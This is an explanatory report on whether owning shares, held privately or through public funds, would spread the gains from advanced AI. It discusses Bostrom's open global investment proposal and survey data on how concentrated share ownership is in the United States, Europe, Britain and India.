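# Would public equity stakes spread the gains from advanced AI widely?

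## What shares are, and how they could carry AI gains to people

Public equity is ownership of companies through shares, and the phrase has two senses. In finance, it means shares that trade on a stock exchange, which anyone with an account may buy. In political debate, it can also mean a stake that a government or other public body owns for its citizens. The two overlap (Norway's oil fund buys exchange-traded shares on behalf of the Norwegian public), but the money goes to very different people. This report calls the first "listed shares" and the second a "public fund".

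If AI systems take over much of the paid work that people now do, the companies that build them could become extremely profitable while many workers earn less. Letting everyone own part of those companies would give people a claim on the profits. The worry is that shares mostly belong to people who are already well off, so a boom in AI profits would simply make them richer.

### Owning part of a company

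A share is a fraction of a company. If a company has a billion shares, someone with a thousand of them owns a millionth of it. Shareholders can gain in two ways. The company may pay them some of its earnings in cash, called a dividend, or the share price may rise, so they can sell for more than they paid. Young, fast-growing technology companies rarely pay dividends, so their shareholders have to sell shares to get cash. Most shares also carry votes on how the company is run.

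Shareholders also take the losses. According to *Stocks*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lenders get their money first when a company goes bankrupt, then holders of "preferred" shares, and ordinary shareholders get whatever remains, which may be nothing. Shares in large companies as a group have lost money in about one year out of three.

The price of a share already reflects the profits that investors expect. Someone who buys into an AI company after the market has come to expect very large profits therefore earns only an ordinary return, unless the company does even better than expected. The largest gains go to people who owned shares before those expectations rose.

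Who can invest early in a company depends on whether it is private or listed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Capital Markets* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, a company that wants to sell shares to anyone must register the sale with the SEC and disclose a lot about its finances. A private company can skip registration, but it may sell mostly to financial institutions and "accredited" investors, whom regulators consider able to bear the risk. Companies usually go public through an initial public offering (IPO), when they first sell shares to the general public. They may put this off for years because staying private lowers compliance costs and gives the people in charge more control. The number of listed US companies has fallen by half over two decades.

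Many people hold shares indirectly, through a fund or pension account, without choosing the companies themselves. Direct holdings are shares in the owner's own name. A mutual fund pools savers' money and buys shares with it. An index fund is a mutual fund that buys every share in a published list, in proportion to each company's market value, so its savers automatically own a piece of any AI company on the list. In a defined-contribution pension, the worker has a personal account that rises and falls with its investments. A defined-benefit pension promises a set payment, so if its shares triple in value, the gain goes to the employer or government behind the promise. A retired teacher with this kind of pension may therefore get nothing extra from an AI boom, even if the pension fund is full of AI shares.

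### From an AI gain to a household

The money passes through four steps on its way from a new technology to a household that owns shares, and a rough formula puts them together:

household's gain from shares = total benefit × part kept as profit × (1 − tax rate) × household's fraction of the shares

The total benefit of AI is what society gains from it, less the harm it does, including lost wages. Companies keep only part of this as profit, since competition pushes them to pass the rest to users through lower prices or better products. Economists call the users' part consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what it costs them. Governments then tax the profits, and often the dividends and capital gains too. Shareholders get what remains, in proportion to the shares they own.

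Judging by past technologies, the part kept as profit is probably small. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators captured only around 3% of the social return on major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) cite this estimate in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, which measures what American users gain from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They asked each of about 2,000 users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one sum of money, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They then used the share of users who accepted each amount to estimate what access is worth.

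In March 2026 the average American user of generative AI wanted $124.50 to give it up for a month. Across 115 million users, that comes to a gain of $172 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this with an estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid for such tools in 2025. A newer survey on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page puts the American gain at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, but the total grew because more people were using the tools. Collis, an economist on the project, estimated in slides that consumers received about 93% of the American gain in 2024, or $97 billion, while the companies had roughly $7 billion in revenue.

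These figures are uncertain because the survey asked an online panel about a hypothetical offer. The estimate may also be too low, since 12% of users turned down even $500. The average comes from a lopsided spread, in which the median user would have given up the tools for about $11 a month and frequent users valued them far more than occasional ones. Income made little difference. The bigger problem is that the $14.2 billion leaves out what businesses pay, and AI companies would earn most from businesses if their systems came to replace paid staff. The 93% therefore applies to consumer chatbots in 2024 and is not a forecast for an economy that runs on AI.

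An example with invented numbers shows how much the capture rate matters. Suppose AI brings a country of 100 million households a benefit of $1 trillion a year, tax takes 25% of profits, and the richest tenth of households own 80% of the shares.

| Part of the benefit kept as profit | Gain from shares, each household in the richest tenth | Gain from shares, every other household (average) | Tax revenue per household | Users' gain per household |
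|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,800 | $50 | $75 | $9,700 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $167 | $250 | $9,000 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $833 | $1,250 | $5,000 |

With a capture rate like the one Nordhaus found, share ownership is close to a side issue, because cheap products do nearly all the sharing. At 50% it matters a great deal, and it is also very unequal. In every row the ordinary household has more to gain from tax revenue, if the government spends it evenly, than from its own shares. (That follows from the 25% and the 80%, and a lower tax or a wider spread of shares would reverse it.)

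The last column also makes the users' side look slightly better than it is, because consumer surplus isn't cash. Someone who has lost their job can't pay the rent with a superb free chatbot, which is a fair reason to care about ownership even when profits are a small part of the total.

### Three routes to ownership

People can already buy AI shares through a broker, a fund or a defined-contribution pension, so this route to ownership needs no new law. It does require savings, and a household's gain is proportional to how much it can invest.

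A government could instead own the shares in a public fund and spend the returns on services or pay them out equally. People with no savings would then benefit as much as anyone, as long as politicians don't divert the money. The third route is a personal capital account, which gives each person their own shares, often with limits on selling them. Supporters call proposals that cover all citizens universal basic capital, and several such plans appeared in 2026.

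What the public gains from the public fund or the accounts depends largely on how they get their shares. If the government buys the shares at the market price, taxpayers have already paid for the expected profits, so the public gains only the return above what the money cost. If AI companies instead issue new shares for free, each existing share becomes a smaller slice of the company, and ownership of some of the expected profits moves from existing owners to the public without the public buying it.

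### Bostrom's open global investment model

The best-known argument for relying on ordinary shareholding comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Governments would set the rules, and buyers all over the world could own shares. He calls this model open global investment (OGI), and takes no side between the version with one company (OGI-1) and the version with several (OGI-N).

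In his fullest example, a single American company lists its shares, and private savers, public funds and foreign governments all buy them. Even strategic rivals of the United States may invest, perhaps with a cap of, say, 20% for any one country. The US government can still block unsafe products but promises not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively.

The company might issue three classes of share with the same right to profit: class A with one vote each, class B with ten and class C with a thousand. Anyone could buy class A, while B and C might go only to citizens of countries that sign up to a framework for responsible AI, with C shares also serving as founders' shares. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration, and says that ideally both votes and profits would be spread widely. But if just 1% of the shares were class C and the rest class A, the class C holders would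 cast about 91% of the votes, and ordinary buyers would share in the profits but have little say in how the company is run.

One argument for OGI is that it relies on existing law. An investor in an American company can sue in an American court, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including a foreigner's. In his August 2025 revision, Bostrom contrasts this with agreements between states. During the Second World War, the United States promised Britain that they would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. He also thinks wide ownership would give powerful people, at home and abroad, a reason to defend the company's independence, and would give rival states a better option than racing or sabotage.

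Bostrom argues that OGI would be fairer than nationalisation. An American state project would shut out everyone outside the United States, about 95.8% of the world's people, even if every American had an equal stake. Under OGI anyone with money to invest could buy in, and he calculates that ownership would be somewhat less unequal worldwide than under an American monopoly. Taxes on AI profits would spread the gains further, as would competition between several companies, which would turn profit into lower prices.

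This argument is strong for the world as a whole but weak within any single country. A saver in Brazil or Japan is plainly better off with the right to buy shares than without it. But an American with no savings would do better with an equal national stake than with the right to buy shares they can't afford. Tax revenue would also be spread unevenly. Bostrom notes that a company's taxes go mainly to the country where it is incorporated, so the United States would collect most of the revenue in his main example.

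Bostrom concedes that the chance to buy shares is unequal, both within and between countries, and that people in poor countries would each have very little influence. He replies that the realistic alternatives, a secret state project or a private company, would probably leave them with less. He also suggests that governments, charities or religious bodies could buy shares for people who can't afford their own. This is a large concession, because those people would then depend on an institution to include them, and the open market would only supply the shares.

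The paper drew several objections when it appeared on the online forum LessWrong. The sharpest came from the computer engineer Wei Dai, who had turned down an invitation to invest in the AI company Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction from AI. By the time of Dai's comment, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Dai objected that OGI would make it legitimate for founders and early investors to collect an enormous windfall for what Dai saw as making the world more dangerous.

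Bostrom replied that the economy doesn't generally tie pay to a person's effect on such risks, and that moral praise and blame might be the better tool. He thought there should be a presumption against taking money back from people who followed the existing rules. He added that governments could raise taxes on the very largest fortunes, for instance by ten percentage points on gains above $1 trillion, as long as rates stayed well short of 100%. Under that example, a founder who made $1.5 trillion would pay only an extra $50 billion.

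Dai's objection is about who deserves the gains, but the numbers also bear on who gets them. Anthropic's value grew from $1 billion to $170 billion while it was private, partly from cash that later investors put in. Ordinary savers could share in that growth only indirectly, for example through listed companies that had invested in Anthropic. Letting everyone buy shares afterwards doesn't give savers direct access to that earlier growth.

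Other readers doubted that the US government could bind itself to leave a hugely valuable AI company alone. Bostrom pointed to continuing foreign demand for American assets, and his paper accepts that investors would need extra legal protection. Readers could also fairly ask what OGI would change, given that he describes it as "basically the status quo". He wants it partly as a yardstick and partly as a reason to resist moves away from it, such as nationalisation.

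Bostrom also raises the objection that nobody would need shares if AI made the world astronomically rich, since a single generous billionaire or a small fraction of a foreign aid budget could provide for everyone. He doesn't rely on this because the boom may be smaller than that, rich people and states may behave differently after such a change, and a promise of future generosity is much less reassuring than a shareholding.

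### What would count as reaching most people

Defenders of shareholding usually cite the proportion of people who own any shares. That figure is useful because someone with no shares gets nothing this way. But it counts a person with $200 in a retirement account the same as a person with $20 million, and a survey that includes defined-benefit pensions will count people whose income wouldn't change if share prices rose.

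So the proportion of the gain that goes to less wealthy people matters as well. Half a population could own shares and still receive only a hundredth of the profits. The test is how much of each extra dollar of AI profit goes to, say, the bottom half, or to everyone outside the top tenth.

The gain may also be small compared with what people live on. Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year and has $10,000 in an index fund, a fifth of it in AI companies. If those companies triple in value and nothing else moves, the household gains $4,000, which is less than a month's pay. If one of its earners also lost a job to AI, that gain would replace the lost pay for a few weeks.

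## Who owns shares in the United States: household balance-sheet data

The richest tenth of US households own about 88% of the shares that people hold outside retirement accounts, and the poorer half own roughly 1%. When share prices rise, the gains are split in much the same way. Both figures are Federal Reserve estimates, with some gaps that matter for AI companies in particular.

### How the Federal Reserve measures shareholdings

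The Fed has run the Survey of Consumer Finances (SCF) every three years since 1989, asking a sample of families what they own, owe and earn. Each family's weight is the number of American families it represents. In *Statistics & Data Visualizations*, the SEC's staff calculate the proportion of households that own shares by dividing the total weight of the families that own some by the total weight of all families in the sample.

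The Federal Reserve (2026) released the 2025 survey on 9 October 2026, along with a staff report, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025*. Median family income rose 7% after inflation between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, while mean income fell 6%, so incomes became slightly more equal. Most families' wealth grew moderately, though a growing number of families seemed to be under financial stress.

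A survey every three years is too infrequent to track a stock market boom, so the Fed also produces the quarterly Distributional Financial Accounts. These start from national totals, which show how much all households together own but not who owns it. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes how staff divide those totals among groups of households. They adjust the definitions in the survey and the national accounts to match. They estimate each group's holdings for the quarters between surveys and project them forward for the quarters since the latest one. They then calculate each group's percentage of each type of asset and apply it to the national total for that asset.

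The newest quarterly figures run to the second quarter of 2026. They were published on 18 September, according to *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026) in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database. That was three weeks before the 2025 survey came out, so the figures for every quarter since late 2022 are still projections from the 2022 survey. The Fed published the 2022 survey in October 2023 and rebuilt the quarterly figures around it that December, according to announcements on its *Distributional Financial Accounts* page. On the same timetable, the 2025 survey would be added to the accounts in mid-December 2026 and could change the numbers below.

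### What each wealth group owns

The accounts rank households by net worth, meaning everything they own minus their debts. The asset category that matters here is "corporate equities and mutual fund shares", which leaves out pensions and retirement accounts. This is how it was divided in the third quarter of 2025:

| Wealth group | Number of households | Percentage of the total | Amount | Average per household |
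|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 135,000 | 23.6% | $13.3 trillion | $99 million |
| Next 0.9% | 1.2 million | 26.6% | $15.0 trillion | $12.3 million |
| Next 9% | 12 million | 37.1% | $20.9 trillion | $1.7 million |
| Next 40% | 54 million | 11.6% | $6.5 trillion | $121,000 |
| Bottom half | 67 million | 1.1% | $0.6 trillion | $9,200 |

The amounts for the top groups come from FRED's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* and its matching series for the top 0.1% and the next 9%. The other amounts are calculated from the lower groups' percentages (the bottom half's is from early 2026). ICI (2025), the trade body for American fund managers, estimates that 72.7 million households are 53.9% of the total, which implies about 135 million households in all.

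The top 1% owned half of everything in the category, or about $21 million each. The next 9%, who are comfortable but not extremely rich, held more than three times as much as the 40% below them. Most of the top 10% are people like dentists, managers and retired couples, but the richest tenth of the group owned most of its holdings.

Share ownership was slightly more concentrated in the second quarter of 2026. The top tenth of households held 88%, the next 40% about 11% and the bottom half 0.6%, according to *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026). *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the top 1% still held more than half.

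The bottom half's figure of 0.6% is odd because it was 1.1% only one quarter earlier in FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. Share prices can't explain a drop that large. Liverance reports that household stockholdings rose by $10.7 trillion in the quarter, a bit under a fifth, so even if the bottom half had gained nothing, its portion would have slipped only to about 0.9%. The likelier cause is a change in how the Fed makes the estimate. In June 2023 the Fed dropped some of the indicators from its model, and this alone lowered the estimated wealth of poorer groups in recent quarters. Either way, the bottom half owns very little, but the move from 1.1% to 0.6% is weak evidence of a real change in ownership.

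In 1989 the next 40%, roughly the American middle and upper-middle class, owned 17.2% of the category, according to FRED's series for that group. Their portion peaked at 21.2% in 2002, after the dot-com crash, then fell to 11.0% by 2019 and was 11.6% in early 2026. That is about a third less than in 1989, although index funds and online brokers have made shares far easier to buy since then.

### How many families own any shares

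In the 2025 survey, 56% of American families held shares directly or through a fund or retirement account (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). That was down from 58% in 2022 but up from 53% in 2019. Only 19% owned shares in their own name, down from 21% in 2022. The Fed thinks part of the jump between 2019 and 2022 was temporary.

Among families that own shares directly, the median holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300, a gap that shows how concentrated holdings are even within this group. These roughly 26 million families together hold some $13 trillion. If each held the median amount, the total would be less than $1 trillion.

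The median family that owned shares in 2022, including through funds and retirement accounts, held $52,000 worth, according to that year's survey as quoted by The Motley Fool. That is a meaningful sum, but it could not replace a salary for long. And 44% of families own no shares.

Ranking families by income instead of wealth gives a similar picture, although some families, such as retired couples with large portfolios and small pensions, may rank low by income and high by wealth. In the 2022 survey, 34% of families in the bottom half by income owned any shares, against 95% in the top tenth (Beren 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*). Among the bottom-half families that owned shares, the median holding was $12,600. Income may be the more useful ranking for the question of AI gains, because people who live on wages are the ones who would need something to replace that income.

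Middle incomes rose between 2022 and 2025, but the proportion of families owning shares fell. Three years is a short period, but this is some evidence that ownership will not spread by itself as people earn a little more.

The gaps between racial groups are also large. In 2022, 66% of White families owned shares in some form, against 39% of Black families and 28% of Hispanic families, according to the Pew Research Center. Among families that owned shares, the median holding was $67,800 for White families, $24,500 for Hispanic families and $16,500 for Black families. Between 2022 and the newer survey three years later, a period that included the AI boom, the median wealth of Black households fell by a quarter, while the median for nearly every other group grew (DeSilver 2026, *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter*).

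### Why published figures disagree

Readers will come across other numbers for the top tenth, and most of the differences come from what people count.

Retirement accounts make the biggest difference. The Fed's quarterly series for shares leaves them out and counts them under pensions, so $200,000 of index funds in a nurse's workplace retirement account doesn't appear in the table above. Including retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's portion from 88% to about 82%, according to a calculation Liverance reports from the 2025 survey. Defined-benefit pensions are spread far more evenly than shares (the richest 0.1% hold only 1.6% of them, according to FRED's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*), but people with these pensions mostly don't gain when shares rise.

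Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* puts household stock wealth at $67.77 trillion at the end of 2025 and the richest tenth's share at about 87%. The Fed's figures by wealth group for the same date add up to only about $58 trillion, so the larger total probably includes retirement accounts, while the 87% matches the narrower series. If the richest tenth's share of the wider total is 82%, applying 87% to it overstates their holdings by more than $3 trillion.

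Estimates of share ownership also depend on what each survey counts. The SCF counts families, while a Gallup poll cited by The Motley Fool counts adults and found that 58% owned shares in April 2026. ICI's figure of 53.9% covers only households with mutual funds, and its recent numbers aren't directly comparable with older ones because it changed its survey method in 2022.

All of these sources measure unlisted companies poorly, which matters here because several leading AI developers spent years as private companies. The Fed's "corporate equities" include shares in privately held corporations, so the table above combines founders' stakes in unlisted AI companies with listed shares such as Apple's. But an unlisted share has no daily market price, so its value is a guess until the company sells shares or lists. A sample survey may also miss the few thousand founders and early staff who hold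 most of this wealth. Ownership of AI shares is probably more concentrated than ownership of shares in general.

### Dividing a $1 trillion gain

Suppose listed AI shares rise in value by $1 trillion and the gain goes entirely to American households, in proportion to the holdings in the table.

| Wealth group | Total gain | Gain per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | $236 billion | $1.75 million |
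| Next 0.9% | $266 billion | $219,000 |
| Next 9% | $371 billion | $30,500 |
| Next 40% | $116 billion | $2,150 |
| Bottom half | $11 billion | $160 |

With the newer figure of 0.6%, households in the bottom half would get about $90 each on average, but most would get nothing because they own no shares.

The example assumes that everyone's portfolio contains the same proportion of AI shares. It also ignores foreign investors, pension funds and charities, which own a good part of any large American company. Subtracting their holdings would shrink every row by the same percentage, so the ratios between rows would not change.

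Retirement accounts soften the result a little. If the top tenth get 82% of the trillion, their average gain is about $61,000, and the average for everybody else is just under $1,500. Without retirement accounts, the other nine tenths average about $1,050. So workplace pensions raise the gain of the ordinary household by some 40%, which is worth having, but the gap between the top tenth and everyone else is still about 40 to 1. (The invented example in the previous section gave the top tenth 80%, which turns out to be close.)

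If a $1 trillion gain lifts the whole market by between 1.5% and 1.8%, the typical share-owning family in the bottom half of the income distribution, which holds $12,600 in shares, would gain around $200. About two thirds of families in that half own no shares and would gain nothing. On the same assumption, the median Black family with shares would gain about $270 and the median White family with shares about $1,100.

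A much bigger boom would leave each group's share of the gains the same, but it could make the dollar amounts large enough to matter. For the average household in the next 40% to gain $60,000, AI shares would have to rise in value by $28 trillion, half the worth of everything in the Fed's category. For the average household in the bottom half to gain that much, AI shares would have to rise by about $370 trillion.

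When shareholders spend part of their gains, that spending becomes other people's income, but the effect is small. Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn, cites a 2025 study by Beach, Gamber and Moran, who estimate that Americans spend about 2.6 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, down from 3.4 cents in 2000. They attribute the decline to wealth becoming more concentrated, since very rich people change their spending less when their portfolios grow. At that rate, $1 trillion of new share wealth leads to $26 billion of extra spending, or about $190 per American household, and only part of that becomes wages.

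### How the gains since late 2022 were divided

The example assumes that new gains follow existing holdings. The rise in share wealth since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 gives a way to check this.

The next 40% owned 12.4% of the category at the end of 2022 and 11.6% in early 2026. According to Chinn's post, households' share wealth rose by a bit over 40% after inflation, which is roughly 60% in ordinary dollars. Every $100 of share wealth in late 2022 had therefore grown to about $160. The next 40% had $12.40 of the $100 and $18.56 of the $160, so they received $6.16 of the $60 gain, or just over 10%. The result hardly changes if the total grew by 40% or 70% instead. In the $1 trillion example, receiving 10% of the gain would cut their amount from $2,150 to about $1,900 per household.

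Between the end of 2024 and September 2025, the shareholdings of the top 1% of households grew by $4.2 trillion and those of the next 9% by $2.9 trillion, out of a total rise of about $8 trillion. The top 1% therefore received 53% of the gain, slightly more than the 50% of shares they already owned. In the year to March 2026, the holdings of the richest 0.1% grew by $2 trillion, or $15 million per household.

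The simple table was therefore about right, though if anything it slightly overstated the gains of people outside the top tenth. These changes also reflect new saving, sales of shares and households moving between groups, so they do not measure price gains alone. They are also projections from the 2022 survey, and in March 2024 the Fed corrected an error that had affected how it divided shares and mutual funds among groups.

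The 2025 survey offers a partial check that doesn't depend on the projections. According to the Fed's findings as Beren reports them, the value of shareholdings, including retirement accounts, rose in line with the market for every income group, so families that stayed invested got proportional gains. But the share of families invested fell from 58% to 56%, equivalent to about 2.7 million households at today's count. A household that sold all its shares in 2023 missed most of the boom.

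During the dot-com boom, from late 1995 to early 2000, the next 40% raised their portion of share wealth from 15.1% to 16.8%. Their portion has fallen during the AI boom. Shares now make up 31% of Americans' combined household net worth, by Chinn's estimate, compared with 26% in 2000.

Because share ownership is concentrated, losses are too. American share wealth fell by about $3 trillion in the week before Chinn wrote in early November 2026. If that loss is divided among the groups as in the table, it comes to more than $5 million for each household in the top 0.1%, about $6,400 for each in the next 40% and under $500 for each in the bottom half. A family with hardly any shares is well protected from a crash, an advantage over a family that put its savings into AI companies near the peak.

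### Does age explain the concentration?

A fair objection is that all these rankings compare people at different stages of life. A 25-year-old nurse with student debt is in the bottom half today but may have a healthy retirement account at 60. If age explained most of the gap between rich and poor, shareholding would spread the gains over a lifetime much better than a snapshot suggests.

Families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest age group in the country, partly because share prices rose, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* reports that their net worth rose 37% in three years, while the youngest families lost wealth. Liverance calculates that 32.3% of families aged 55 to 64 are worth at least $1 million, compared with 21.5% of all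 families.

But age alone can't explain concentration on this scale. According to CBS, the oldest group, aged 75 and over, has 18 million households. If they owned all US shares in equal amounts, the richest tenth of households, or 13.5 million, would own 75% of the shares. The actual figure is 88%, so there must also be large differences in share ownership between people of the same age.

Liverance's figures for people close to retirement support the same conclusion. Among families aged 55 to 64, about two thirds are worth less than $1 million, and the top tenth starts at $3.46 million, compared with $2.54 million among all families. Among all families, the wealth needed to enter the top tenth is about 2.5 times the wealth needed to enter the top 21.5%. Among families aged 55 to 64, the ratio is about 2.3, if wealth rises smoothly between the two known points. The distribution within this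 age group is only slightly flatter, at least in this range. These cut-offs are for total wealth, including houses, so they are only indirect evidence about shares. Shares are usually more concentrated than houses, so a direct test would probably show a wider gap.

Timing weakens the objection further. A 25-year-old who starts saving after AI profits have pushed up share prices misses that gain. Young people also buy shares with their wages, so someone whose career AI cuts short at 30 may never build the comfortable portfolio that the life-cycle argument predicts for them at 60.

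## Who owns shares outside the United States: surveys and wealth estimates

In the United States, 56% of families own shares in some form. In the euro area and Britain, about a third of adults hold shares, funds or similar investments outside their pensions, and in India fewer than one household in ten does. Bostrom's case for the fairness of his open global investment model relies partly on an estimate of how unequally the world's shares are spread. The surveys suggest that they are spread more unequally than he assumed.

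### How many people own shares

Euro area central banks usually survey household finances every three years. The latest results, from the 2023 wave of the Household Finance and Consumption Network's *Household Finance and Consumption Survey*, cover almost 90,000 households. In the euro area, 11.4% of households owned listed shares in their own name and 14.2% owned mutual funds. Some owned both, so between 14.2% and 25.6% owned at least one. Almost every household had a bank deposit, and 60% owned their home.

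Most of these shareholdings are small. Among households with listed shares, the median holding was €10,000 and the mean was €61,200. The proportion of households owning shares rose by 0.7 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, but the median holding fell by 11.4% after inflation. Share prices fell by only about 5% after inflation over the same period, so part of the drop in the median probably reflects new owners who bought very little.

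*Stockholding in Europe* (Christelis, Georgarakos and colleagues, 2026), a second European source, gives much higher numbers. It uses the European Central Bank's online consumer survey, which covers adults aged 18 to 71 in 11 euro area countries. Between 2020 and 2024, 23% of these adults held shares directly and 34% held shares, mutual funds or both. The 34% is an upper limit for share ownership, since some mutual funds hold only bonds.

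The 23% is about twice the central banks' figure for households, although the household percentage should normally be higher, because a household counts as an owner if any member owns shares. Christelis and colleagues point to differences in question wording, country coverage, sampling and interview method. Their online panel also had trouble recruiting older and less educated people. Weighting corrects for this, but people willing to fill in online surveys may also be more willing to use online brokers. The real figure for direct ownership is probably between 11% and 23%.

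The consumer survey is more useful for following the same people over time. About 10% of non-shareholders entered the market each year, and more than 20% of shareholders left it. If both rates stayed constant, the proportion of people owning shares would settle where entries equal exits, at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20), or one third. That is close to the 34% the survey found. To reach half the population, Europe would have to double the rate at which people start investing or halve the rate at which they stop. (Some of the apparent turnover may just be people answering the same question differently a year later, in which case ownership is more stable than it looks.)

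More than half of non-investors in the poorest quarter by income said they didn't invest because they didn't have enough money, compared with about 30% in the richest quarter. About 30% of non-investors in the poorest quarter cited fear of risk, compared with 40% in the richest. New investors had lower incomes and less financial knowledge than established ones, and the average fraction of savings put into shares hardly changed as participation rose. The recent growth in European share ownership has therefore come from many people making small purchases.

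Britain's main source is the *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), for which the Financial Conduct Authority, the country's financial regulator, interviewed 17,950 adults between February and June 2024. It found that 20% of adults held shares directly, and 17% had a stocks and shares ISA, a tax-free investment account. In total, 35% had some kind of investment, down from 37% in 2022. That total excludes pensions, property and collectibles but includes bonds and cryptocurrency, so it too is an upper limit for share ownership outside pensions.

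Only 9% of British adults with a household income under £15,000 held shares directly, compared with 30% of those on £50,000 or more. The gap by housing was slightly larger, as 33% of people who owned their home outright held shares, compared with 10% of renters. Lack of money doesn't fully explain why people don't invest. According to the FCA's *Helping consumers navigate their financial lives*, only 56% of adults with at least £10,000 available to invest held mainstream investments in 2025.

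The industry's figures show faster growth than the regulator's. The consultancy Boring Money found that the proportion of British adults who invest rose from one in four in 2020 to one in three, according to Nelson's *Low-cost platforms spur one in three UK adults to invest*. The regulator's figure rose only from 32% to 35% between 2020 and 2024. The two sources roughly agree on the current level, but the regulator's is probably the better guide to the trend because it uses a random sample of addresses.

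India is the best-documented case among poorer countries. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, commissioned interviews with 91,950 households in 400 towns and 1,000 villages between May and July 2025 for its *Investor Survey 2025* (2025). Only 9.5% of households, or about 32 million out of 337 million, held any securities product, a category that covers shares, mutual funds, corporate bonds, derivatives and property trusts. The figure was 15% in cities and 6% in rural areas. According to Reuters' *Less than 10% Indian households are invested in securities markets*, 6.7% of households held mutual funds and 5.3% held shares.

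In India, 63% of households had heard of at least one of these products, far more than owned one. Even in the nine largest cities, where 89% had heard of one, only 23% had invested.

India's stock market has also boomed, with the value of companies on its main exchange rising from about ₹101 trillion in the 2014–15 financial year to ₹470 trillion in October 2025. Part of that increase came from new companies listing, so it overstates the return to investors. More than nine in ten households had no direct stake in the market at the end of that decade. SEBI ran an earlier survey in 2015, but it warns against comparing it with the later one because the first sample was skewed towards places with many investment accounts. The surveys therefore can't show how much the boom increased participation.

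### Why the percentages don't line up

The surveys differ in whom they count and what they count as owning shares. The table sets out the main figures.

| Place and source | Date | Who counts | What counts | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Federal Reserve | 2025 | Families | Shares held directly, in funds or in retirement accounts | 56% |
| United States, Federal Reserve | 2025 | Families | Shares held directly | 19% |
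| Euro area, Household Finance and Consumption Network | 2023 wave | Households | Listed shares held directly | 11.4% |
| Euro area, Christelis and colleagues | 2020–24 | Adults aged 18–71 | Shares held directly | 23% |
| Euro area, Christelis and colleagues | 2020–24 | Adults aged 18–71 | Shares or any mutual fund | 34% |
| Britain, FCA | 2024 | Adults | Shares held directly | 20% |
| Britain, FCA | 2024 | Adults | Any investment except pensions, property and collectibles | 35% |
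| India, SEBI | 2025 | Households | Any securities product | 9.5% |
| India, Reuters | 2025 | Households | Shares | 5.3% |

Comparing the 56% with India's 9.5% would make Indian share ownership look too low relative to American ownership. The American figure includes retirement accounts, while SEBI counts the Employees' Provident Fund and the National Pension System separately as non-securities products, although both invest partly in shares. The dates also differ, even within a single survey. Interviews for the European 2023 wave ran mostly from October 2022 to May 2024, but Greece's took place in 2025.

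Direct holdings are the fairest comparison, and Americans hardly stand out there, since about 19% of American families own shares in their own name, as do 20% of British adults. Most of the overall American lead comes from funds and workplace retirement accounts, which many Europeans either don't have or have in a form that these surveys leave out. Even counting private pension plans, fewer than 40% of euro area consumers invest in the stock market, compared with 62% of Americans in a Gallup poll, according to SUERF's *Why do euro area consumers not invest in stocks*, a policy note from a European network of economists.

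### How concentrated the holdings are

Wealth is more evenly spread in the euro area than in the United States, but financial investments are almost as concentrated. According to *Introducing the Distributional Wealth Accounts for euro area households* (Blatnik, Bobasu and colleagues, 2024), the richest tenth of euro area households held 56% of net wealth at the end of 2023, compared with around two thirds in the United States. The richest tenth in the euro area held about 80% of shares, investment funds and bonds. In the United States, the richest tenth hold 88% of shares and mutual funds, or about 82% when retirement accounts are included.

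Statisticians build these European accounts much as the Federal Reserve builds its own. Surveys miss many of the richest households, so they estimate those households' wealth separately, partly from media reports about large fortunes. They then spread any remaining gap in proportion to what each household already has. The results depend on these assumptions, and the central banks label the results experimental.

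The Brussels Times' *Belgium's richest 10% have less net wealth than a decade ago* cites central bank figures showing that the richest tenth's portion of Belgium's listed shares fell from 90% in 2014 to 80%, while their portion of investment funds rose slightly, from 74% to 76%. Across the euro area, the 40% of households just below the richest tenth held a somewhat larger part of shares and bonds in 2023 than in 2015, whereas the same group in the United States lost ground over a longer period. Concentration can evidently fall while markets rise, although Belgium's 80% is still far from an even spread.

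Shares also make up a much smaller part of household wealth in Europe than in the United States. Multiplying the proportion of owners by the average holding gives about €7,000 of listed shares and €9,500 of mutual funds per euro area household, or roughly 5% of average net wealth. Chinn estimates the figure for Americans at 31%. The European figure is too low because the survey misses some rich households and leaves out pensions, but even tripled, it would be only about half the American one. If share prices doubled, the average European household would become perhaps 5% to 15% richer, and most of the gain would go to the top tenth.

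Housing matters far more than shares to the wealth of the poorer half of Europeans. It makes up about 63% of the group's net wealth, and bank deposits make up another quarter. Blatnik and colleagues calculate that a 10% rise in house prices increases the group's wealth by more than 10%, because many of its homeowners have mortgages. A rise in share prices benefits the wealthiest people most.

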